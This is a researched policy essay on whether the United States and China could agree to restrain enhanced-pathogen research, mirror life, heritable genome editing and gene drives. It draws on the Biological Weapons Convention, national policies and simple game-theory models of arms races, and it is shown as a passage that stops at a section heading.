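# Could the United States and China Agree to Restrain Advanced Genetic Engineering? What Great-Power Arms Control Suggests

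## What would be restrained, and what the two countries have already promised

Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of the genetic material of living things, from viruses and crops to human embryos. Since 2012 biologists have had a tool called CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen place and lets them change the sequence there. The work has since become cheaper, faster and more precise. Reading DNA has also become cheaper and faster. The first human genome took thirteen years and $2.7 billion to sequence, but by 2024 a laboratory could sequence one in under a day for $600, according to Patrick and Barton's *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (2024).

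The United States and China lead the field, and officials in both countries treat it as a matter of national security. Biberman notes in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that in 2016 US intelligence agencies listed gene editing among the technologies that could produce new weapons of mass destruction. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University described biology as the "strategic commanding heights" of competition between great powers.

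Most genetic engineering goes into medicine, farming and industry, and few people want to stop it. Interest in a US-Chinese agreement centers on a few activities that could do great harm if they went wrong or were misused. The phrase "advanced genetic engineering" unhelpfully lumps these activities together, even though they differ in who wants them and who would be harmed.

### Four activities

Ordinary laboratories already enhance pathogens as part of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent, usually a virus, new or stronger properties. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a 2026 report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. A weapons programme might want the same results for other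 reasons. An enhanced virus that escaped could infect people anywhere, including its makers' compatriots. Patrick and Barton describe one laboratory accident in 2016, when a graduate student working alone on a vaccine in a high-containment laboratory pricked her finger and reported it only after falling ill. She had a mosquito-borne disease that threatened nobody else, but a highly contagious virus might have spread.

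Governments worry about only some of this research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classifies research as "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. First, the work must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, or bringing back an eradicated one. Second, it must be capable of serious damage to society, whether to public health, farming, the economy, security or the environment.

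Many of the molecules of life have a "handedness", like gloves, and all known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror organism, which does not exist, would consist entirely of the opposite versions. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that curiosity and plausible applications had led some researchers to begin early work towards one. Several of the 38 scientists who signed the article had held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. The signatories now think that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Any limit would have to distinguish mirror organisms from single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. *Risky Business*, from the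 Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, warns against confusing such molecules with a living, self-copying organism.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and the change passes to descendants. Editing other cells in a patient's body, as doctors now do to treat sickle cell disease, does not affect descendants. Parents who carry a genetic disorder might want heritable editing, and so might companies that hope to sell it. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), from an international society for cell and gene therapy, objects to "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice. The people at risk are the resulting children and their descendants, none of whom had a say. A mistake would not cause an epidemic, so a rival state has less obvious reason to fear mistakes. It might instead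 fear another country's success if that country began to use the technique for enhancement.

A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that raises its own odds of being inherited. An animal passes an ordinary gene variant carried on one of a pair of chromosomes to about half of its offspring, but it passes a drive to nearly all of them, so the drive can spread through a wild population. Public-health researchers would like to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and some conservationists would like to use them against invasive rodents. Patrick and Barton note that the technique could alter an entire species. The harm would fall on ecosystems and the people who depend on them, possibly in countries that never agreed to the release, since mosquitoes cross borders.

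All four are dual-use: the same knowledge, equipment and often the same experiment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This causes most of the difficulty in restraining them. A government can check a limit on missile range by measuring the missile, but to ban only harmful virology, it has to determine what the virologist intends.

### Pauses, bans and the forms an agreement could take

A pause, or moratorium, halts an activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, while a ban has no end date. People who call for "a halt" often don't say which they mean. Rivals can accept a pause more easily because neither gives anything up for good, but a pause also gives both a reason to keep their teams and equipment ready for when it ends.

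Heritable editing has mostly attracted calls for a pause. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* describes a 2019 proposal from several prominent CRISPR researchers and bioethicists for a temporary worldwide halt to creating gene-edited children. Laboratory research and non-heritable treatment would have continued, and each country would have kept the right to decide for itself later. In 2025 three organisations from the gene and cell therapy field asked for a ten-year halt because they considered the practice still far too risky (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The proposals on mirror life sound more like a ban. Adamala and colleagues say nobody should create it unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

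US policy pauses federal funding for a wide category of pathogen research and bans it for a narrower category within it. An executive order of May 2025 suspended funding for research that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function work. The suspension lasts until federal agencies have issued guidance under the July 2026 policy and set up the new reviews. After that, this research can receive federal money again if an independent panel finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. Research that does meet the definition gets no federal money, and the policy sets no date for that to change.

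Mutual restraint means that two states each hold back from an activity because the other does, with or without a treaty. Parallel restraint means that each limits itself by its own law or policy, without a signed agreement between them. Parallel restraint is also mutual if each government keeps its rule only as long as the other keeps a similar one. A state can also restrain itself unconditionally. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it.

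The loosest form of agreement would be matching domestic rules, which need no negotiation and which either government could repeal on its own. A joint political statement goes further because both leaders endorse the same text, but no court or treaty body enforces it. A treaty is legally binding, and the most demanding treaties also require inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of these, and both countries joined it in 1997, according to the University of Macau's *Multilateral treaties comparing China and the US* (2021).

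Inspectors provide verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Without it, each side has to worry about breakout, in which the other leaves the agreement, or breaks it secretly, to gain a lead before anyone can respond. A weak inspection system will reassure nobody if cheating brings a decisive advantage, but two states that see no use for what the agreement bans may need hardly any inspection.

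States have also moved from unilateral declarations to a binding treaty. In November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare. Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom then declared that they had no biological weapons and intended to make none. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, which includes a negotiating history, says governments generally recognised that such declarations could not replace a binding commitment. The Soviet Union initially wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, while the United States wanted to settle biological weapons first because it considered them more tractable. The Soviet Union accepted the American approach in March 1971, and that August the two governments submitted identical drafts.

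### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The result was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons. The BWC prohibits their development and production.

The United States became a party to the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it took effect. China did not take part in the negotiations, and in 1972 its representative at the United Nations called the convention a "sham" because it did not cover chemical weapons. China acceded on 15 November 1984, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). By December 2025 the treaty had 189 parties.

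Article I bans parties from ever developing, making, storing or obtaining biological agents or toxins of a kind, or in an amount, that has "no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment for hostile use of such agents. The rule depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden organisms, so defensive research stays legal and the ban covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972, "whatever their origin or method of production". A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but a tonne of it with no medical explanation would be a violation. An outsider who knows exactly what is in a laboratory's freezer may therefore still not know whether it is lawful.

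The convention also requires each party to prohibit and prevent the same conduct by anyone on its territory or under its jurisdiction, including universities and companies. A party that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The convention has no inspection system. It lasts indefinitely, which makes it a ban rather than a pause, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

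The BWC covers less of the four activities than one might expect. It forbids a state to enhance a virus as a weapon but, on a plain reading, allows the same enhancement for a vaccine study. It would cover a mirror bacterium or a gene drive made to do harm, but probably not one made out of curiosity or to control malaria. It does not cover heritable editing of human embryos at all. The treaty's prohibitions depend on intent, although much of what people fear from these technologies is an accident.

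Not every party has kept the promise. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after ratifying the convention, and in 2024 the US State Department raised concerns about compliance by China and other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

### Promises since then

Each government has added rules of its own. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, prohibits the development, manufacture and possession of biological weapons, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Beijing also wants a verification system for the BWC. The US policy of July 2026 goes beyond the treaty in one respect, by withholding federal money from dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms, even when the purpose is peaceful. The policy still allows the development of essential medical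 products and countermeasures, and it does not yet cover privately funded research.

The same policy encourages a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it. This invites parallel restraint, but at an awkward time for joint work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) names China among the "countries of concern" where federal funding of such research must end, and the 2026 policy extends the ban to all federally funded life-science research in those countries.

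Americans and Chinese have agreed, though not as governments, that mirror organisms "should never be created". The phrase comes from the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published in February 2026 after a series of Track II talks (talks between non-officials, which governments follow but which do not bind them). Much of the rest of the statement concerns terrorists and other non-state actors, a danger that both governments can condemn without giving up anything themselves. The statement does not mention heritable editing or gene drives.

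The two presidents have not done the same. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the governments announced eight outcomes, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). They include a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing on genetic engineering.

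### Where opinion divides

Some people think rivalry rules out further restraint, because neither government will hold back in a field it expects to decide the balance of power. The NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, describes such a rivalry, writing that China is out to dominate the field and that "the window to act is closing". Others think the two countries could agree to narrow bans on activities that offer little benefit and threaten them both, most obviously mirror life. A third group thinks the two governments need to pause all dangerous genetic engineering, and could do so if their leaders took the danger seriously enough.

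These camps disagree about whether rival powers that limited their weapons in the past did so out of prudence or only gave up what they no longer wanted. The Soviet violation of the BWC may show that bans on biology fail, or only that bans without inspectors do. The camps also disagree about whether any inspector could tell forbidden work from permitted work in a modern laboratory, and whether Washington and Beijing can control their own scientists and companies well enough to make promises on their behalf. The new talks on AI are relevant to these questions because the same two governments are discussing another dual-use technology that neither wants to give up.

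## The view that rivalry rules restraint out

People who think rivalry rules out restraint expect biotechnology to decide which country is richer and which has the stronger army. They fear that a government that stopped work would discover a breach only after its rival had pulled ahead, so a pause would reward whichever side cheated. Few writers say outright that rivalry makes restraint impossible. Most of these arguments come from Americans who want their country to win a competition, and several of them also favour limited talks with China.

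### A contest for leadership

The fullest statement of this view is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). Congress set up the bipartisan commission, which interviewed more than 1,800 people over two years. The commissioners concluded unanimously that China was rising quickly towards dominance. They said the United States had three years to respond, after which it might never catch up. That period ends in spring 2028.

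Much of their evidence concerns research and business. In 2010, researchers in the United States published 45% of the world's most highly cited papers on synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms), and researchers in China 13%. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7% and the Chinese share had risen to 60%. Chinese companies launched 3% of clinical trials in 2013 and 28% ten years later. The market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew a hundredfold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion. In a 2024 industry survey, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least some of their manufacturing. In *Pathogen as Policy*, a memo for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Sobolik (2025) adds that China's share of drug discovery rose from 5% to 40% in about three years, though he doesn't say what counts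 as discovery.

China has caught up fast, but how far it has come depends on the measure. Biberman cites a count of all synthetic biology research over the 18 years to 2022, in which the United States led with 34% and China came third with 13%. Recent highly cited papers are a better guide to where the field is going, while the cumulative count is a better guide to which country has more experience. The commission itself notes that the United States still has more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country.

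The commissioners fear dependence as much as weapons. They imagine researchers in Shanghai curing cancer and Beijing withholding the drug during a crisis over Taiwan, while Americans protest to demand that their government abandon the island. They also imagine soldiers with engineered strength and intelligence, and untraceable pathogens. They cite Beijing's withholding of information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that it does not honour international commitments. Sobolik worries that China could engineer a virus that spares its own population, or prepare a vaccine in advance and deny it to others. These scenarios are conjecture. Sobolik cites writings by Chinese military scholars and two cases in which US authorities found Chinese nationals with pathogens, but he describes no evidence of orders from Beijing in either case.

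Biberman examined intent more carefully, comparing three hypotheses: that China pursues biotechnology for peaceful purposes only, for peaceful and defensive purposes, or for offensive purposes as well. She reviewed Chinese strategists' writings and the capabilities of Chinese laboratories and factories, and searched for conclusive evidence of hostile intent. She found ample ambition and capability, but too little public evidence to determine what Beijing intends. A pessimist would consider this uncertainty reason enough to keep racing, because a government that waits for proof of hostile intent may wait too long. Biberman, however, concludes that the two countries need deep and sustained diplomacy.

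The commission proposes to speed up American innovation and slow China down. It asks for at least $15 billion over five years, a coordinating office in the White House and a fund to invest in start-ups. It would restrict American investment in some Chinese biotechnology and bar companies that work with US national security and health agencies from using certain Chinese suppliers. It criticizes moratoria as "essentially a stop-work order on innovation", and argues that innovators lose time, money and public trust with each unexpected halt. That is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one if China stops too.

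The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wants common rules. It would work with China "where prudent" on laboratory safety standards, but it looks to allies for anything tighter. Its *Protect Biotechnology with U.S. Allies and Partners* urges allied governments to align their export controls so that adversaries cannot simply buy from the country with the loosest rules.

Both governments are now proposing new economic restrictions. In October 2026 the Trump administration included biotechnology in its proposed limits on American investment in China, a step the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that China proposed restrictions the same month on exports of certain technologies, including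 cell and gene therapy platforms. Bettelheim also reports that the commission, in a new analysis of 57 licensing deals with Chinese firms since 2023, warned that Western drug companies were signing earlier in a drug's development and handing over know-how as well as money.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows what must be true for the pessimists to be right. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

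Two states each choose whether to develop a dangerous technology. If both restrain themselves, each scores 0. A state that develops alone gains G but risks an accident that would harm everyone. The expected harm to each state is c, so the developer scores G − c. The other state also suffers a loss of position, L, and scores −L − c. If both develop, neither gets ahead and the expected harm doubles, so each scores −2c.

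| | Rival restrains itself | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −L − c |
| **State develops** | G − c | −2c |

A government that expects its rival to hold back does better by developing only if G is larger than c. If it expects its rival to develop, it gets −2c by developing and −L − c by holding back, so developing is better only if L is larger than c.

| | Example | Both restrain | Develop alone | Left behind | Both develop |
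|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c above G and L | G = 3, c = 10, L = 8 | 0 | −7 | −18 | −20 |
| c between G and L | G = 3, c = 5, L = 8 | 0 | −2 | −13 | −10 |
| c below G and L | G = 10, c = 5, L = 8 | 0 | 5 | −13 | −10 |

In the top row, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Even a state that knows its rival is cheating would rather fall behind than double the danger. Under these assumptions, it makes sense for the United States to forswear mirror life even if others pursue it, as RAND advises.

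In the middle row, neither side wants to break a working agreement, because developing alone scores −2 and keeping the agreement scores 0. But a government that expects its rival to cheat will race, because racing then scores −10 and holding back scores −13. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing can therefore persist, depending on whether the two sides trust each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. The general formula for this threshold is (L − c)/(L − G).

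The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, the case the pessimists have in mind. Each state does better by developing the technology, whatever the other does, so both end up at −10 when they could have had 0. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain 5 by cheating.

A fourth possibility, with c below G but above L, gives the game of chicken, in which each side wants to develop only if the other doesn't. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs chicken with brinkmanship, the stag hunt with adopting safe practices, and the prisoner's dilemma with capability races. But a race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gains and losses of position both outweigh the shared danger.

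Much of the recent formal work on such choices concerns AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care about their lead. It models each state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. People who see biotechnology as a contest for supremacy reason in much the same way.

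*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that can retaliate after a first strike can wait and survive, but a state that waits while its rival builds a dangerous AI still suffers if the rival loses control of it. This is why the state left behind in the simple model loses c as well as L. The paper makes a harsher assumption than the model, which is that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. If that were true of biology, each side would lose c rather than 2c in a race, and a state would never gain by holding back while its rival raced. But two programmes are more likely than one to leak a virus in a laboratory accident, so a state that stays out makes itself somewhat safer.

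### What detection would have to achieve

An agreement can survive even a prisoner's dilemma if cheating is likely enough to be discovered. Suppose a state that develops in secret is discovered with probability p, and its rival then develops too. The expected value of cheating is (1 − p)(G − c) − 2pc. Cheating has no expected gain when p is at least (G − c)/(G + c).

With G = 10, the threshold is one third when c = 5 and about 0.82 when c = 1. The safer technology needs stricter policing because the penalty for cheating in this model is the race that follows, and a race in a fairly safe technology is a weak penalty.

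Governments would also have less reason to pay for that policing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, points out that the gain from cooperation limits what each country will give up for verification, including any secrets that inspectors might expose. In the simple model, that gain is 2c, the difference between mutual restraint and a race. Each side would give up as much as 10 to catch one cheat in three when c is 5, but no more than 2 to catch four in five when c is 1. This part of the pessimists' case is strong, because governments have the least reason to fund inspection for the agreements that need it most.

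The formula assumes that discovery wipes out the cheat's head start. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that if the costs of discovery arrive late, they deter less, so an agreement needs more monitoring. Suppose a cheat who gets caught keeps half of G. With c = 5, the threshold rises from one third to one half. With c = 1, the cheat scores 3 even when caught, so cheating is worthwhile even if detection is certain, and no inspection system could hold the agreement together. Breakout is most dangerous in this case. The commission is in effect claiming that biotechnology works this way when it warns that the United States might never catch up.

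### Defence in place of negotiation

Someone who expects cheating to succeed will want to limit what it can achieve. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose making the United States so good at detecting, tracing and recovering from a biological attack that an adversary would expect to gain little from launching one. They think blocking attacks and threatening punishment are increasingly inadequate as AI and cheap DNA synthesis give more people dangerous abilities. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) agree that blocking attacks is not enough alone, because weapons work can be hidden inside legitimate science and investigators may struggle to identify who was responsible.

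Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a large programme. A national monitoring system would look for known and unknown pathogens in wastewater, and a permanent forensic service would try to tell natural outbreaks from accidents and attacks. Biotechnology companies would form an emergency reserve, modelled on the one that lets the US government call on civilian airliners. The government would also develop prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses and rebuild domestic drug manufacturing. Sobolik likewise wants more virus monitoring at airports, and he would require any nucleic acid vaccine covered by the big public health insurance programmes to be made in the United States. His other proposals are sanctions, divestment and bans on doing business with certain Chinese firms. None of his six recommendations requires China's agreement.

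That independence is the main attraction of resilience, but negotiation still matters because a well-defended country can accept the risk of an agreement. In the model, good defences reduce L, since falling behind a rival matters less to a country that can protect itself. If L falls from 8 to 4 in the trust dilemma in the middle row, c exceeds both G and L, and restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

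Defences can also make restraint harder. If better vaccines halve c from 5 to 2.5 while G stays at 10, the detection threshold rises from one third to 0.6, because a race is less frightening. If they also halve G, the threshold stays at one third. That might happen with a weapon, which is worth less against a protected population, but vaccines would not reduce the gain from a commercial lead. Defensive work can look threatening too. Sobolik treats a Chinese vaccine prepared in advance as a possible sign of attack, and Chinese analysts could read American stockpiles the same way.

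No such programme can address some of the harms. Wastewater monitoring would not help a child whose parents chose a genetic edit that went wrong. Vaccines might not work against mirror bacteria, which might evade the immune system that vaccines rely on. Alongside resilience, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a structured dialogue with China on reducing the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to earlier dialogues on nuclear terrorism.

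### How each side estimates the danger

The pessimists' case is weakest on c. The commission's figures on papers, trials and market value help to estimate G and L for biotechnology as a whole, but they can't be used to estimate c. That is an expected cost, the probability of harm multiplied by the amount of damage, and for many of these experiments neither number is well known. Two governments could agree on how bad an engineered epidemic would be and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of its likelihood.

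*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this objection to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that the dangers are great enough to make the race a trust dilemma, in which states could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect. In the simple model, too, the detection threshold falls to zero as c rises towards G. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise calculates how harmful a race must be before a pause serves each state's own interest. These arguments apply to biology only where the danger is comparably large relative to the gain. They give no reason to pause work on a cancer drug, though few people propose such a pause. The commission's best evidence concerns medicines and manufacturing, so it leaves open whether G exceeds c for enhanced viruses or mirror life.

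Biberman warns that the drive to outcompete a rival could lead to lapses in security and judgement and end in an accidental catastrophe, which is a reason to think c is higher than it looks. The model assigns each programme the same c whether or not it is racing. If haste makes both laboratories more careless, the loss from a race exceeds 2c, and the prospect of a race deters cheating more strongly.

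However, an agreement needs both governments to see this. Suppose G is 10 and one government puts c at 5 while the other puts it at 1. The agreement then needs a detection rate of 82%, because the less worried government is more likely to cheat. Suppose instead that one government puts c at 12. It would hold back even after discovering a breach, so a rival that knew this could cheat without fearing a race. A frightened government therefore has a reason to hide how frightened it is, which makes it harder for the two to agree on the danger. A scientific assessment that both sides accept could help an agreement more than extra inspectors would, because it would change both estimates at once.

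The gain from going alone is also open to dispute. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm Than Good* (2022) argues that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on collaboration across borders, above all between the United States and China. If so, a country that broke an agreement and lost its partners would gain less than G suggests. Recent business decisions partly support this argument. Bettelheim notes that Western companies such as AstraZeneca and Pfizer have gone to China for faster trials and approvals. But the export restrictions that Beijing proposed in October 2026 give some support to the commission's fear that China will one day use this dependence as leverage.

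The terms of an agreement can also reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements on AI and suggests asking which would give the first defector the smallest advantage. If both sides can resume work quickly, a cheat gains only a short head start. The readiness that a pause encourages on both sides therefore has the benefit of making secret cheating less rewarding.

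It also matters whether each country thinks it is ahead or behind. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In biotechnology both countries can see themselves as the laggard. The commission thinks the United States is slipping, and Biberman reports Xi Jinping's argument that without scientific power China would be defenceless against exploitation and aggression. Neither government could easily win support at home for a freeze if its people thought it would preserve the other country's lead.

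Washington has not always acted as if falling behind would be irreparable. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) reports that the commission completed its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. A government that shared the commission's estimate of L would be unlikely to do this. Either Washington puts L lower, or it does not base its decisions on any consistent estimate. Both possibilities count against the theory that two calculating states have no choice but to race.

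### Repeated dealings

The model so far covers only one decision, but the United States and China will face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it every year, and that if either breaks the agreement, the other finds out by the following year and both develop from then on. A government that cheats scores G − c once and −2c every year afterwards. If a government values next year's results at a fraction d of this year's, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when d is at least (G − c)/(G + c), the same expression as the detection threshold. With G = 10 and c = 5, next year's results need to count for only a third as much as this year's. Even with c = 1, a government that discounts the future by less than about 18% a year would do better by keeping the agreement.

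Repetition can therefore sustain an agreement that would fail if each side chose only once, unless the first side to break out wins for good and cannot be punished later. The commission assumes something close to this when it warns that America may never catch up, but its own figures are evidence against it. The United States had led the field since the 1970s, and on the commission's measure of highly cited papers it lost a commanding lead in synthetic biology in 13 years. China could presumably lose a lead too. Leadership in biotechnology as a whole does not seem permanent, although a particular weapon might still give its owner a decisive advantage for a short time.

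Li (2019), a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argues for cooperation while accepting much of what the pessimists say. Li wrote *China and the U.S. Must Cooperate to Control Gene-Editing Risks* after the biologist He Jiankui caused an outcry by producing gene-edited babies. Li concedes that "no country will easily give up such cutting-edge technology" and that governments find it hard to trust one another, but still wants the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and Japan to sign an agreement first, because they have the largest markets and the best prospects of turning gene editing into an industry.

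The dangers Li describes include failed attempts at human enhancement and a black market that sells biological weapons to terrorists and criminals. Those weapons could hurt either country, so they belong in c. Some would come from people neither government controls. An agreement among the largest markets might also reduce G, because a company that broke the rules would have fewer places to sell.

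Li has less to say about a state that signs an agreement and secretly continues the work. The article relies partly on moral pressure among scientists, which might restrain a university researcher who wants a reputation abroad but would do little to stop a military laboratory. Li also calls on the major powers to "take the lead in prohibiting gene editing", although the same article welcomes gene editing as a treatment for cancer and genetic disease. Negotiators could not use a ban that broad and would have to name the kinds of editing that both countries could do without.

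## The view that narrow bans are within reach

Li's ban would have been too broad to negotiate because both countries want much of what it would have forbidden. Other advocates of restraint look for activities that endanger both countries and give neither an advantage. In the payoff model, a government does better by forgoing such activities whether or not its rival does, so an agreement to ban them would need little trust.

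Mirror life is the main example. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts it with nuclear weapons. In January 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union, China and three other countries resolved that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. By then the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many governments were unwilling to forgo a bomb of their own. Later treaties limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it.

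Cuéllar and colleagues think governments can do better this time because nobody has made a mirror bacterium and few people see much use for one. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, and some early enthusiasts hoped to use nuclear explosives for large-scale excavation. A mirror bacterium might be used to produce mirror molecules, but chemists can already make them without one.

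### Why scientists fear mirror bacteria

Immune cells recognise many invaders through receptors that fit the invaders' molecules, and the fit usually depends on handedness. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at what happens before antibodies appear. The cells that detect and seize invaders also use handed receptors, so the body might not notice a mirror infection in time.

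Outside the body, viruses and amoebae limit the numbers of natural bacteria. Two of the 38 scientists who signed the 2024 warning argue in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might resist most of these predators and spread like an invasive species. People, animals and possibly plants could then keep catching infections from their surroundings.

No country could easily protect itself from mirror life. The World Health Organization (WHO) expects few existing antibiotics to work, according to its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). It thinks scientists should be able to develop vaccines for people, though making and distributing them quickly would be very hard. Protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. This supports the claim that mirror life offers no military advantage, because a government that secretly vaccinated its own population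 would still have unprotected crops, livestock and forests.

These are predictions about an organism that nobody can study. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the scientists' technical report. Some researchers point out that certain carbohydrates already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life ranked about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, who helped raise the alarm, replies that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything.

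Experiments could settle part of this argument without bringing anyone closer to a mirror organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that he and a colleague have already run computer simulations, which suggest that few antibiotics would work against such bacteria.

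A ban does not have to wait for the results. If a mirror organism offers almost no benefit, even a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough not to make one. Doubts about the danger matter much more for research on mirror molecules, because banning it could deprive patients of new drugs.

### The warning of December 2024

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria was one of their favourite ideas. The foundation awarded $4 million to a group of researchers that year. Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union also supported mirror biology.

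Esvelt began studying the risks at about the same time, with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who later co-wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, but none of them could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined them and became convinced that the danger was real.

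The group published its warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The 38 authors came from nine countries and included two Nobel laureates. One of the Chinese authors was Zhang Weiwen, of Tianjin University's centre for biosafety research. The group opposed even mirror organisms with built-in safeguards to stop them surviving outside a laboratory, because someone else could remove the safeguards. It asked funders to declare that they would not pay for such work. It also said that scientists might do limited, open research on how to counter mirror life, as long as nobody created it or its essential precursors.

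Others soon backed the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers endorsed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not support research leading to a mirror microbe.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The committee is made up of experts, and its concept note for a study of synthetic biology carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of member states. *Mirror Life*, published by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March 2026, proposed a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. None of these recommendations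 binds a government. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life.

### How far off it is

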